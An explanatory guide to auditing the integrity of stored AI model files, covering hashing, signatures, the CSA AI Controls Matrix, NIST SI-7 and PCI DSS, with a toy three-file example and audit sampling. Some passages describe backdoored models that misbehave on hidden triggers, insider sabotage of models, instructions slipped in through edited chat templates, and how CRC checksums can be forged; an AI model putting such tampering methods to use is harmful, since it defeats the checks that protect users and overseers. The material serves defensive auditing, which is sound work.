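# Auditing the integrity of stored AI model files: monitoring, alerts and the response to a failed check

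## Model files, hashes and what an audit of them asks

Integrity monitoring of stored AI models regularly checks that a model's files are still the ones somebody approved. It usually relies on hashing, in which a program computes a short value (a hash) from each file and compares it with the value the organisation recorded when it accepted the model. If the values differ, the file has changed. An audit examines whether the organisation runs these checks on every model it stores and whether anyone acts when a check fails. Cloud providers that store models for customers need this monitoring as much as the companies that train the models. So does any firm that downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) and runs it on its own machines.

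### What a model is on disk

A trained language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 TB. A copy on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, has 118 files. The weights are in files numbered up to 96, most of them about 17 GB each. The copy also contains much smaller files, including a 7 kB configuration file and several Python scripts. The successor, K3.1 Pro, was released in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026) and has the same number of parameters.

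The model file set is everything needed to load a model as intended. It includes the weight files, the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. The configuration gives the model's dimensions and settings. The tokenizer converts text into the numbered pieces that the model processes, and the chat template puts a user's messages into the format used in training. Some sets also contain loading code or adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify the main ones. The set may be stored in a folder on a server or as objects in cloud storage, often in several copies.

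Altering a small file in the set can do as much harm as altering a large one. Someone who edits the chat template can slip an instruction into every conversation. If the set includes code for loading the model, that code runs on the machine that loads it, with the permissions of the loading process. The usage instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page include the setting that lets a software library run Python code shipped with the model.

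An engineer can read a configuration file or a script and notice something odd, but cannot check model weights this way. Reading Kimi K3 at one number a second would take about 89,000 years. The larger obstacle is that Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, so each is one of only sixteen codes, and an altered code looks as ordinary as the original. A weight's effect also depends on how it combines with a vast number of others.

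Casual testing will not reliably expose a change to a model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites earlier work on backdoored networks, which misbehave only on inputs containing a trigger chosen by the attacker, and the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results of stolen or altered weights. Reading the file is also unreliable, so the practical course is to compare the stored bytes with the approved ones.

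### From bytes to a hash

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a very common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Hugging Face's page *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors* lists a SHA-256 value beginning e23d53ee for a 4.86 GB weight file. Anyone with a copy of that file can compute its hash and check whether it matches the one on the page.

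The computation goes through the file in order:

1. The program pads the end of the file, adding a record of its length, so that the total divides evenly into blocks of 64 bytes.
2. It starts from a fixed 256-bit value that the SHA-256 standard specifies.
3. It mixes the first block into that value through 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and logical operations, which produce a new 256-bit value.
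4. It mixes the second block into the new value, and so on to the end. The last value is the hash.

A 17 GB weight file has about 266 million blocks. A change in any block alters the running hash value, and every later step builds on that altered value. Hashing uses no secret key or randomness, so the same bytes give the same hash on any machine.

The effect of a tiny change is easy to see with one-character files. In the usual encoding the letters b and c differ in a single bit. Their SHA-256 values are:

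```
b  3e23e8160039594a33894f6564e1b1348bbd7a0088d42c4acb73eeaed59c009d
c  2e7d2c03a9507ae265ecf5b5356885a53393a2029d241394997265a1a25aefc6
```

The two hashes differ in 120 of their 256 bits, close to the 128 expected for two unrelated random values. An auditor therefore can't tell from a failed comparison whether someone altered one weight or replaced the whole file.

### Why matching a given file is harder than finding any matching pair

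There are 2^256 possible SHA-256 values and far more possible files, so different files with the same hash must exist. The method is secure only if nobody can find them. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts with a particular file and looks for a different one with the same hash. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two different files that share a hash.

Birthdays illustrate this. A room must hold 253 other people for an even chance that at least one of them shares your birthday. Only 23 people are needed for an even chance that some two of them share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and a match in any pair counts.

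The same counting applies to hashes. With a sound hash of *n* bits, each new file has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching a given value, so finding a second preimage takes about 2^n attempts. But *k* files form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and this number reaches 2^n when *k* is only a little above 2^(n/2), so finding any two files with the same hash takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. For SHA-256, the two figures are roughly 2^256 and 2^128, both out of reach. With a shorter or flawed hash, a collision may be feasible when a second preimage is not.

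### Which attacker each check stops

A checksum is a value computed from a file to reveal changes. For accidental damage, such as from a failing disk or an interrupted copy, a simple checksum like CRC-32 works well. It treats the file as one long polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the 32-bit remainder. It misses random damage in about one in four billion cases. But CRC was not designed to resist tampering. An attacker can change a file and then directly calculate four extra bytes that restore the original remainder.

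An intruder who wants to alter an approved file without changing its cryptographic hash must solve the second-preimage problem. Nobody has a practical way to do this, even for the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. Cryptographers regard both as broken because people can create collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same hash. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary computer now produces them in seconds. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

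MD5 collisions let a dishonest supplier prepare harmless and harmful versions of a file with the same hash, submit the harmless one for approval, and swap in the harmful one later without failing an MD5 check. The risk of using MD5 for monitoring therefore depends partly on where the files came from, but there is little reason to keep it when SHA-256 and BLAKE3 have no known practical collision or preimage attacks.

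The choice between SHA-256 and BLAKE3 is mostly about speed. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a small model by present standards with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a conventional processor, depending on the algorithm. If its file holds four bytes per parameter, hashing Kimi K3 at the same slow rate would take about an hour and three quarters. SHA-256 has to process each file in sequence, although many processors have special instructions for it and a program can hash several files at once. BLAKE3 splits a file into small chunks, hashes them independently and combines the results in a tree, so many processor cores can work on a single file. Gan and Ghodsi also use trees, on graphics processors, and their fastest configuration ran 269 times as fast as their conventional baseline. A tree built from SHA-256 gives a different result from plain SHA-256 on the same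 file, so the recorded value and the later check must use the same construction.

Even a sound hash fails against an intruder who can change both the file and the recorded value. If the list of hashes sits in the same folder as the model, with the same write permissions, the intruder can alter the weights, compute the new hash and overwrite the old one. A digital signature on the list reveals this kind of change. The signer computes a hash of the list and combines it with a private key to make the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify who signed the list and that it has not changed since. The intruder can still rewrite the list, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key. Signatures do not protect against a person who controls the key, or against tampering before the signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security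 industry coalition CoSAI, warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. Because the signature covers a hash, signing an MD5 value does not fix the collision problem.

AI models found new attacks on several cryptographic schemes during 2026, but the outlook for hashes is good. Hashes belong to symmetric cryptography, the branch that uses no public keys. Aumasson (2026), a co-designer of the hash function BLAKE3, argues in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that language models will not overturn this branch. The main evidence is encouraging but indirect, because it concerns a cipher, AES-128, rather than a hash. Anthropic's Claude Mythos improved an attack on a version of AES-128 cut from ten rounds to seven, but found no attack on the full version.

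A quantum computer making a trillion searches a second would need some 800 million times the age of the universe to find a file matching a known SHA-256 value, according to an executive at the security company Tenable, as reported by 南 (2026) in *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*. The arithmetic is correct, because quantum search cuts the 2^256 attempts to about 2^128, which would take about that long at a trillion a second.

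Signatures are more exposed, because a large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures in wide use today. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new theoretical attack on ML-DSA, one of the standards meant to replace them. A group of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of compromising the standard. They advised continuing the move to such schemes and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. Days later, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Anthropic and OpenAI said that unpublished weaknesses found by their unreleased models posed no immediate threat to the public, and recommended a faster migration. A simple precaution for anyone who stores models is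 to record the algorithm's name next to every hash and signature, so that old records stay clear if the algorithm later changes.

### A model of three files

Take a toy model with a weight file containing the letters abc, a tokenizer file containing the word hello, and a configuration file containing the digit 0. Suppose the digit controls whether the loading program may run code shipped with the model: 0 forbids it and 1 allows it. On the day of approval the organisation hashes each file and writes down the results. This list of files and hashes is the manifest, and the recorded hashes are the baseline for later comparisons. Some weeks afterwards somebody changes the 0 to a 1. The next integrity check recomputes all three values (the first eight digits are enough to show here):

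| File | Baseline | Computed at the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | match |
| tokenizer.json | 2cf24dba | 2cf24dba | match |
| config.json | 5feceb66 | 6b86b273 | **differs** |

Any SHA-256 tool will reproduce these values if the files don't end with a line break. Comparing file sizes would have missed the change, because the altered file is still one byte long. Checking the modification date could have missed it too, because whoever changed the file could have reset the date.

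The model fails the check even though two of its three files, including the weights, are intact. CoSAI sets the same rule for real models, where verification succeeds only if every component matches. A single hash over all three files would also have failed, but it would not have shown the engineer which file to look at. The table also doesn't show who changed the digit or whether they had permission. An approved update produces the same mismatch if nobody updates the baseline. A change is unauthorised if no one with the authority to approve it did so, even if the person who made it was allowed to log in.

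### What the auditor asks

The organisation compares the hashes, and the auditor judges whether it does so dependably. This requires criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The criteria are the requirements the organisation has to meet, from a standard, a contract or its own policy. The evidence is whatever the auditor can inspect or reproduce, such as system settings, logs and test results. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement of how far the evidence shows that the organisation met the criteria.

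Suppose the owner of the toy model has a policy of checking every model weekly and reporting any failed check within an hour. The auditor asks for the records of one thirteen-week quarter and finds twelve completed checks. In the remaining week, the job stopped halfway because a disk was full, and nobody noticed. The auditor reports this missed check as an exception to the policy, even if no file changed all quarter. Intact files today don't prove that the files were intact that week, since an intruder could have altered one and restored it before the next check.

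Such an audit covers three questions, which closely follow the guidelines for control MDS-08 in the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

An auditor first checks whether integrity monitoring exists and covers every stored model. A policy document shows only that the organisation intends to monitor its models. A job that checks the main production model may still miss the copy in a second data centre, or an adapter that a team uploaded last month.

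The auditor next assesses whether the monitoring would detect an unauthorised change. That depends on the hash algorithm, who can write to the baseline, how often the checks run and which files they read. In the toy case, a job that hashed only the weight file would have passed the altered model every week.

Last, the auditor asks what happens after a failed check. Logging the mismatch in config.json protects no one if no one reads the log. Someone has to be told about it, find out whether the change was legitimate, and have the authority to keep the model out of service until they know.

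## What security standards require of those who store models

Control MDS-08 of the AI Controls Matrix is the most direct requirement to which an auditor can hold an organisation that stores models. Two older sets of rules for ordinary files, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one from the payment card industry, are much the same but stricter on some points. US federal agencies must follow NIST's controls, and businesses that handle card data accept the card rules in their contracts. The AI Controls Matrix is voluntary, so it applies to organisations that adopt it or promise a customer to follow it.

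### The wording of MDS-08

The Cloud Security Alliance requires organisations, in version 1.1 of the matrix (June 2026), to "calculate and compare checksums using cryptographic hashes of model checkpoints" to detect unauthorised modifications. They must do so at least once a year, more often if the risk warrants it, or whenever a model changes hands.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so the control, read literally, would not cover config.json, the one file that somebody changed in the toy model. The audit steps for cloud providers refer more broadly to stored model files. The auditor and the organisation should agree in writing, before the audit starts, that the control covers the whole model file set.

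The words "cryptographic hashes" rule out CRC-32 but don't clearly rule out MD5, which is a cryptographic hash, though a broken one. However, the first audit step for cloud providers allows "checksums or other methods". A provider that used only CRC-32 would therefore pass this step but still breach the control, because the audit steps are guidance on testing the control and can't loosen it.

The "or" in the interval is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a company that checks a model on arrival never has to check it again. The audit steps for most other roles expect both a yearly check and another after each change of hands or update. That is the sensible reading, because a check on arrival can't reveal a change that someone makes in storage six months later. What counts as a change of hands is less clear. A download from another company surely counts, but an engineer copying a model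 from the training cluster to the servers that run it may not, even though a file is easy to alter during the copy.

### Audit steps for each role

The matrix divides the AI industry into five roles and gives auditors a separate list of steps for each. A cloud service provider supplies computers and storage, and a model provider develops and releases models. An orchestrated service provider packages models into services that other companies build on. An application provider builds the finished product, and an AI customer uses it.

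| Role | Steps | When checks should run | Alerting | Response to a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service provider | 5 | In line with risk | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrated service provider | 6 | On receipt, during orchestration and deployment, yearly, after any change of hands | No | Yes |
| Model provider | 7 | Yearly, after any transfer | No | **No** |
| Application provider | 6 | On receipt, before deployment, during operation, yearly, after any update | No | Yes, with escalation and remediation |
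| AI customer | 6 | Same as application provider | No | Same as application provider |

The cloud provider's list covers monitoring, detection, alerting and response, frequency, and protection against tampering. It is the only one of the five lists that mentions alerting, but it gives little detail. Its step on tampering, for example, could refer to the permissions on the model files, the security of the recorded hashes, or both. The model provider's list is more explicit on this point and includes a check of the access controls and backups for the location where the checksums are stored. That check would also be useful in an audit of a cloud provider.

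The Cloud Security Alliance gives model providers seven steps for creating, protecting, verifying and sharing checksums, but none for responding when a checksum doesn't match. This omission is strange because the provider holds the original model, and an altered original can reach every customer who downloads it.

The omission looks more like uneven drafting than a decision. The model provider's guidelines under another control, MDS-13 on file formats, describe the duties of orchestrated service providers, so someone evidently pasted in the wrong text. The matrix's general incident controls also apply to model providers and fill part of the gap. An auditor can still ask a model provider what it does after a failed check, but should cite those controls or the company's own policy as the criterion.

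The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps for orchestrated service providers are the most useful on evidence. The auditor checks that each result includes a timestamp, the method used and the outcome, and that the provider passes results securely to the companies and customers that depend on it. Recording the method lets a later reader of the log tell whether "passed" meant a SHA-256 comparison or only a check of the file size.

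The Cloud Security Alliance's six-step guidelines require application providers to verify models before deployment and keep verifying them during operation. This suits a firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. The alliance gives AI customers the same six steps word for word, but they work less well for a customer who reaches a model only through a provider's website and has no files to hash. In its controls matrix, the alliance tells auditors that a customer's main responsibility for training security is due diligence on its suppliers. The same approach makes sense for model verification, with the customer asking the provider for evidence that the checks ran and passed.

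Many companies have more than one role. A laboratory that trains a model, stores it in its own data centre and sells a chatbot built on it is a model provider, in effect a cloud provider, and an application provider. Its auditor should combine the lists for all three roles, and the missing response step then matters much less.

### Verifying signatures at every load

The next control in the matrix, MDS-09, requires organisations to sign their models and verify the signatures whenever a model changes hands or a system loads it from storage. Loading means reading the files into the memory of the machines that run the model, usually when a server starts or restarts.

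A valid signature on a manifest shows only that the list of hashes is genuine. To verify the weights, the software must also hash every file in the set and compare the results with the list. Done properly, MDS-09 therefore includes the same comparison that MDS-08 requires at least once a year. A company that restarts its servers every night would make this comparison about 365 times a year.

A check at load can also stop an altered model before it answers any user, but it does little for files that nobody loads. Suppose a server starts in January and runs until June, and an intruder alters the stored files in February. The copy in the server's memory is unaffected, but nobody learns about the intruder for four months. Backup copies may go unchecked for years, until the organisation needs them. MDS-08 covers these cases, so the two controls work best together.

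The audit steps for MDS-09 also differ by role. For orchestrated service providers, the auditor confirms that verification happens at every load. Application providers and customers need procedures for responding when a signature fails. The cloud provider's three steps cover the signing tools it offers customers, how it verifies signatures on the models it hosts, and its documentation. They don't mention loading, although the control itself does.

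### SI-7, the federal control on integrity

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of controls for computer systems of every kind. Control SI-7 requires an organisation to use integrity verification tools to detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and to act when it finds one. The organisation must specify which software, firmware and information the control covers and which actions it will take. The fifth revision of the catalogue added the requirement to act, according to Open Security Architecture, a site that publishes the NIST controls with commentary.

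The blanks let SI-7 cover almost anything, including a model's weights (information) and its loading script (software). But a company that lists only its operating system files can satisfy SI-7 even if nobody checks several terabytes of weights on the same machines. An auditor should therefore first read what the company wrote in the blanks.

NIST adds numbered enhancements to the basic control, and four of them bear directly on stored models:

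- SI-7(1) sets the timing of checks. The organisation can choose startup, particular events, a regular frequency or a combination. The owner of the toy model might write "every file in the manifest, whenever the server starts, after any copy to a new location, and every Monday".
- SI-7(2) calls for automated tools that notify named people or roles of a discrepancy.
- SI-7(5) calls for an automatic response, such as shutting the system down, restarting it or applying some other safeguard.
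- SI-7(7) makes the detection of unauthorised changes part of the organisation's incident response.

An organisation's baseline determines which of these it must adopt. (Baseline here is NIST's term for a standard package of controls, not a list of recorded hashes.) NIST has baselines for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The low baseline omits SI-7. The moderate baseline includes the basic control, the timing of checks and the link to incident response. Only the high baseline adds automated notification and automatic response. A moderate-impact system can therefore comply with every applicable part of SI-7 even if a mismatch triggers no automatic message.

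SI-7 is also lenient about the type of check. Its discussion mentions parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks alongside cryptographic hashes, and the first two detect accidental changes but not those made by a careful intruder. Another enhancement, SI-7(6), requires cryptographic mechanisms, but none of the three baselines includes it. MDS-08 is stricter about the type of check.

### The weekly check in the payment card rules

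Businesses that store or process card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. Requirement 11.5.2 requires them to use a change-detection mechanism that alerts personnel to unauthorised modification of critical files, and to compare those files at least once a week. Alerting is part of the requirement itself and does not depend on an enhancement or a particular role.

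Modification includes changes, additions and deletions. Additions are easy to overlook because a program that checks only the files listed in the manifest will find the toy model's three files intact but won't detect a fourth, perhaps a Python script, that somebody has put in the same folder.

The requirement describes critical files as those that rarely change but whose alteration could indicate a compromise. It does not name AI models, but the weights of a finished model fit this description well. Monitoring tools usually come with a list of critical operating system files, but the business has to identify the critical files of its own applications. A bank that uses a model to flag fraudulent card payments should add the model's files to the list. Its customer service chatbot may be entirely outside the scope of the card rules if it has no connection to card data.

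To test the requirement, the assessor examines the tool's settings, the files it monitors and the results of its monitoring. These are good steps for any audit of stored models. PCI DSS Requirement 10.7.2 also obliges the business to detect, report and promptly address failures of critical security systems, including change-detection mechanisms. In the toy example, where a full disk stopped one weekly check and nobody noticed, an assessor would report both the missed comparison and the undetected failure. Under Requirement 12.10.5, the business's incident response plan must cover alerts from change detection.

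The weekly interval in requirement 11.5.2 is deliberate. According to the text of the standard reproduced by SECURITM, a compliance service, the neighbouring requirement 11.6.1, on tampering with payment pages in the customer's browser, allows either weekly checks or an interval the business has justified in a targeted risk analysis, but 11.5.2 offers no such alternative. PCI DSS does let a business replace many of the prescribed methods with its own controls if it can demonstrate to the assessor that they meet the same objective. A yearly comparison would be hard to defend, though, because the objective is that nobody can tamper with a critical file without setting off an alert.

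Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that version 4.0.1, which contains these requirements, was still current in June 2026, when the council opened a comment period on it. An auditor should check for a newer version before relying on the requirement numbers.

### NIST's unfinished rules for AI systems

NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI through a planned series of overlays, each of which selects controls for one kind of system and explains how to apply them there. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 20, 2026. It is now NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The planned overlays still cover ordinary predictive models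 as well as language models and agents. Documents published before the change keep the old title, so an auditor may encounter both titles.

Model weights and configuration settings are among the components the project names, but the overlays are running late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline instead and moved the target for the draft to April to June 2026. After the October renaming, the project's page still had the outline but no full draft. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

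The outline, from NIST (2026), covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. NIST proposes to include SI-7 and the automatic response in SI-7(5), but the outline does not explain how to apply either to a model. The list of proposed controls, which NIST describes as incomplete, omits automated notification, SI-7(2). NIST also assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, which omits SI-7(2) too. If the final version keeps this selection, a system could shut itself down because a file had changed, without any specific requirement to notify a named person, although the outline does cover alerts from general system monitoring.

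The best clue to NIST's thinking on intervals is in a different control, on vulnerability scanning. The outline suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from a risk assessment. A later overlay for AI developers may be more relevant to stored weights, since NIST is considering mapping its controls to the security-critical model artifacts in its existing guidance for developers. None of this yet gives an auditor a criterion to apply, but an organisation can adopt the ideas in its own policy, which then becomes the criterion.

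### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it covers | Interval | Alerting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-08 | Model checkpoints | At least yearly, by risk; after any change of hands | In the cloud provider's audit steps only | In every role's audit steps except the model provider's |
| MDS-09 | Signed models | Every load and every change of hands | Not specified | In the steps for orchestrated service providers, application providers and customers |
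| SI-7 | Whatever the organisation names | Set by the organisation under SI-7(1) | SI-7(2), high baseline only | Basic control, plus SI-7(5) and SI-7(7) |
| PCI DSS 11.5.2 | Critical files in scope of the card rules | At least weekly | Required | Through requirement 12.10.5 |
| NIST overlay outline | Predictive AI systems | None yet for SI-7 | General monitoring only | SI-7(5) proposed |

MDS-08 and MDS-09 name models but leave the most doubt about alerting, and PCI DSS, which has the strictest alerting rule, does not mention models. An organisation that wants a sound policy can combine them. It can check what MDS-08 requires to be checked, widened to the whole model file set, run the check at load as in MDS-09, and follow PCI DSS for alerting and weekly comparison. It can use SI-7 as the framework, because all of these requirements fit in the blanks that SI-7 leaves for the organisation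 to fill in.

### Is a yearly check enough?

MDS-08 is meant to detect unauthorised changes, but it appears to allow just one check a year. A change made the day after the annual check could go unnoticed for almost twelve months, or for good if the intruder restored the original file before the next check. If the organisation keeps its access logs for 90 days, the record of who made the change may be deleted before anyone looks for it.

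A yearly check is also awkward to audit. Auditors want to see that a control worked throughout a period, but a yearly check leaves only one result, and an audit covering one quarter may find none. A weekly check leaves 52 results a year.

There are still good reasons to let each organisation decide how often to check its stored models. Some models are much more exposed than others. One may be in a shared folder that forty engineers can write to, and feed a product with millions of users. Another may be a retired version kept for legal reasons on write-once storage, which prevents files from being overwritten and which NIST's catalogue recommends for protecting integrity. Checking the retired model every week would achieve little, and if the archive is on tape, the weekly reads would be slow and would wear out the tapes. For the shared folder, a week between checks may be too long. No single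 interval would suit both, and many organisations would treat a fixed one as a target and never check more often.

The cost of hashing is a weaker argument. A program that reads and hashes one gigabyte a second needs 26 minutes for the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3, or about 0.25% of a week. A provider with a petabyte of models, about 640 times as much, could check everything weekly with two such programs, each running for nearly six days a week. That expense is modest for a company of that size.

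The more serious objection to a risk-based interval is that the organisation decides for itself how often to check. A team that finds weekly checks inconvenient can write a risk assessment that concludes they are unnecessary, and the auditor cannot point to a specific interval in the standard to challenge it. The cloud provider's fourth step, which has the auditor verify that frequency matches risk, partly answers this objection. The auditor can test the risk assessment against who has write access to the files, how often servers load them, how long the logs are kept, and what a tampered copy could do.

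On that test, a yearly check can be adequate for a dormant copy on write-once storage, provided the organisation verifies the copy again before anyone loads it. A yearly check is hard to justify for a model in daily use, although the checks at load make up for much of the weakness if MDS-09 is working. If MDS-09 isn't working, an organisation that checks a live model once a year may meet the minimum in MDS-08 but fail its requirement to take account of risk. The auditor should report this failure as a flaw in the design of the control, even when the annual check took place on time and every file matched.

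An organisation's policy can also be stricter than the standard. The toy model's one missed weekly check breaches the owner's policy, though not MDS-08, and would breach a customer contract that promised weekly checks.

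## Establishing that monitoring exists and covers every model

The first step for MDS-08 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) is to verify that the provider has implemented integrity monitoring for stored models. That could mean a policy that calls for weekly checks, a program set up to run them, or a year of results showing that the program ran. The auditor has to establish which of these the provider has, and for which models.

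### Written down, configured, operating

Monitoring exists on paper if an approved policy requires it and names someone responsible. It is configured if a program on the live system is set to hash particular files at set times and compare the results with the baseline. It operates if the program did so throughout the audit period. A company can have working checks without a policy, for instance because an engineer has run a weekly job for years on their own initiative. The auditor should give credit for the results but still report the missing policy, because the checks could stop when the engineer leaves.

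The methods for gathering evidence come from SP 800-53A, a guide for assessors whose current revision NIST (2022) published to match the latest revision of its control catalogue. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, define the same methods in a related guide for organisations outside government that handle sensitive government information. To examine is to review documents, settings or records. To interview is to discuss them with the people involved. To test is to run a mechanism under specified conditions and compare what it does with what it should do. For the owner of the toy model, with its policy of weekly checks, the evidence might look like this:

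| Grade | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written down | The policy, its approval and the models it covers | The person the policy makes responsible | Nothing to run yet |
| Configured | The job's live settings: folders, schedule, hash algorithm, location of the baseline | The engineer who maintains the job | Run the job on one model while the auditor watches |
| Operating all year | Results for every week, and the history of changes to the job | Whoever was on duty in a week with a gap | Recompute some hashes and compare them with the recorded results |

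Settings are better evidence when the auditor sees them on the live system, because an emailed screenshot may come from a test system or from last month. Running the monitoring job also reveals faults that don't appear in the settings. For example, the job's account may lack permission to read some of the folders on its list, and the program may skip them without reporting an error.

Interviews are most useful for finding other evidence. The definition of an interview in *800-53a*, a set of online notes on NIST's guide, includes leading the assessor to the location of evidence. For example, if an engineer mentions that the disk filled up in October, the auditor knows to check the logs from that month.

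To show that monitoring operated all year, the auditor needs records of the checks that passed as well as those that failed. In *SI*, an online copy of NIST's integrity controls, the evidence list for the basic control, SI-7, includes records that the tools produce about unauthorised changes. Only the enhancements, such as SI-7(1) on the timing of checks, add records of the scans themselves. An auditor who used the basic list alone might receive no records of failures and be unable to tell whether every file was intact or the checks had never run.

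Auditors can use records from other systems to confirm that the checks took place. Hashing Kimi K3 means reading all 1.56 TB of it, which leaves read requests in the storage system's access log. If the job reported "passed" four seconds after it started, it would have had to read about 390 GB a second, so it probably compared file sizes or dates instead. The job's change history is also useful because it can show when the job was set up, which may have been shortly before the audit.

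The Cloud Security Alliance has separate controls for the logs this evidence depends on. LOG-10 requires that audit records be protected from unauthorised modification and deletion. This matters because an administrator who can alter a model may also be able to edit the results of its checks. LOG-14 requires that the accountable party be notified immediately when the monitoring system itself fails, as it did when the toy model's disk was full.

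Ross and Pillitteri use two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second also applies when the assessor could not obtain enough information to decide. If a company has lost its records of a weekly check for April to June, the auditor can't report that the check ran all year, even though it may well have.

### Comparing the registry, the storage and the monitoring job

A monitoring job can run every week without errors and still leave out models. To find the omissions, the auditor compares three lists: the model registry, which is the organisation's catalogue of its models and their versions; the storage listing, which shows what is on the disks or in the cloud account; and the monitoring configuration, which lists the models the job is set to check.

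Suppose a company has 240 model versions in its registry, and all of them are in storage. The storage system contains 263 model directories. The monitoring job covers 228, all of them registered. Assuming one directory per version, the comparison gives:

| Group | In registry | In storage | In monitoring | Directories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and monitored | Yes | Yes | Yes | 228 |
| Registered but unmonitored | Yes | Yes | **No** | 12 |
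| Unregistered and unmonitored | **No** | Yes | **No** | 23 |

MDS-08 is about stored models, so the company's monitoring coverage is 87% (228 of 263). The company might report 95% by counting only the 240 registered models. The 23 unregistered directories are the more worrying group, since nobody has accounted for them. They may be abandoned experiments or forgotten copies, but one could also be an altered model that an intruder placed where a server will load it.

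The auditor should match the monitoring job's entries to the model registry by model name, version and location, because equal totals can hide differences. For example, if the job and the registry each list 240 models, but ten of the job's entries are for models the company has since deleted, ten registered models are unmonitored.

The auditor also has to compare the registry and the storage in both directions. Starting from the registry reveals missing models. Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, on files in a store that works like Amazon's S3. Their program requested each file on a fixed list of expected files and marked it as missing if nothing came back. It found all 830 files that the researchers had deleted. But this check can't find files that aren't on the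 list, so to find the 23 unregistered directories the auditor has to start from the storage listing and look up each directory in the registry.

With the comparison done, and some inquiry into the causes, the auditor could report:

Company policy requires a weekly check of every stored model. On 30 November 2026, 35 of the company's 263 stored model directories (13%) had no integrity monitoring, so the company's monitoring would not detect an unauthorised change to them. Twelve of the 35 hold registered versions, two of which serve customers. The research team uploaded all twelve with a tool that does not add new models to the monitoring job. The other 23 are not in the registry, and the company does not yet know who created them. The company should bring the twelve under monitoring, correct the upload tool, and find out who created each of the 23 before registering or deleting it.

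The auditor does not claim that anyone altered a model, because there is no evidence either way. The auditor advises against deleting the 23 directories straight away because one of them might be evidence of an intrusion. To check whether the twelve registered models are intact, the company needs to compare a current hash of each model with an earlier trusted one, perhaps from the team that trained the model.

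The company may object that the unregistered directories hold only scratch copies that no customer uses. That is a reasonable argument if no production server has permission to load them, which the auditor can check. The company could then exclude scratch space from the policy in writing, with approval from someone authorized to accept the risk. Without that exclusion, the policy still applies to every stored model.

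Even a careful comparison can miss files. The storage listing covers only the accounts and data centres the auditor knows about. The auditor may find others by checking bills from cloud providers and by searching the company's servers for very large files or common model file extensions. The listing is also a snapshot, so a model stored in March and deleted in September will not appear in a November listing. The auditor can find such models in the storage system's log of uploads and deletions. Finally, the monitoring job may hash only the weight files of a model on its list, so the auditor should open a few entries and compare the files the job reads with everything in the model's directory.

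### How many records to check

If the company stored all 228 monitored versions for the whole year and checked them weekly, it should have 228 × 52 = 11,856 results. An auditor can read only a sample of these by hand.

Suppose a share *p* of the records is faulty, for instance because a result has no matching log entry. An auditor who checks *n* random records will miss the problem with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5% of the records are faulty, the chance of finding no fault in 59 records is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. An auditor who finds no fault in 59 records can therefore have 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are faulty. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 records without a fault.

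If one record among 59 is faulty, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one fault and still conclude that the rate is below 5% should plan from the start to read 93 records.

NIST's basic level of coverage is a representative sample of items by type and number. Higher levels include more items, and according to *800-53a* the most thorough includes those especially important to the audit's objective. For stored models, these would be the versions with the most users.

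The formula is reliable only if the auditor draws at random from all 11,856 combinations of model and week that the schedule requires. A sample from the log of completed checks would miss any check that failed to run. The auditor should look for the result of each sampled check and count a missing result as a fault.

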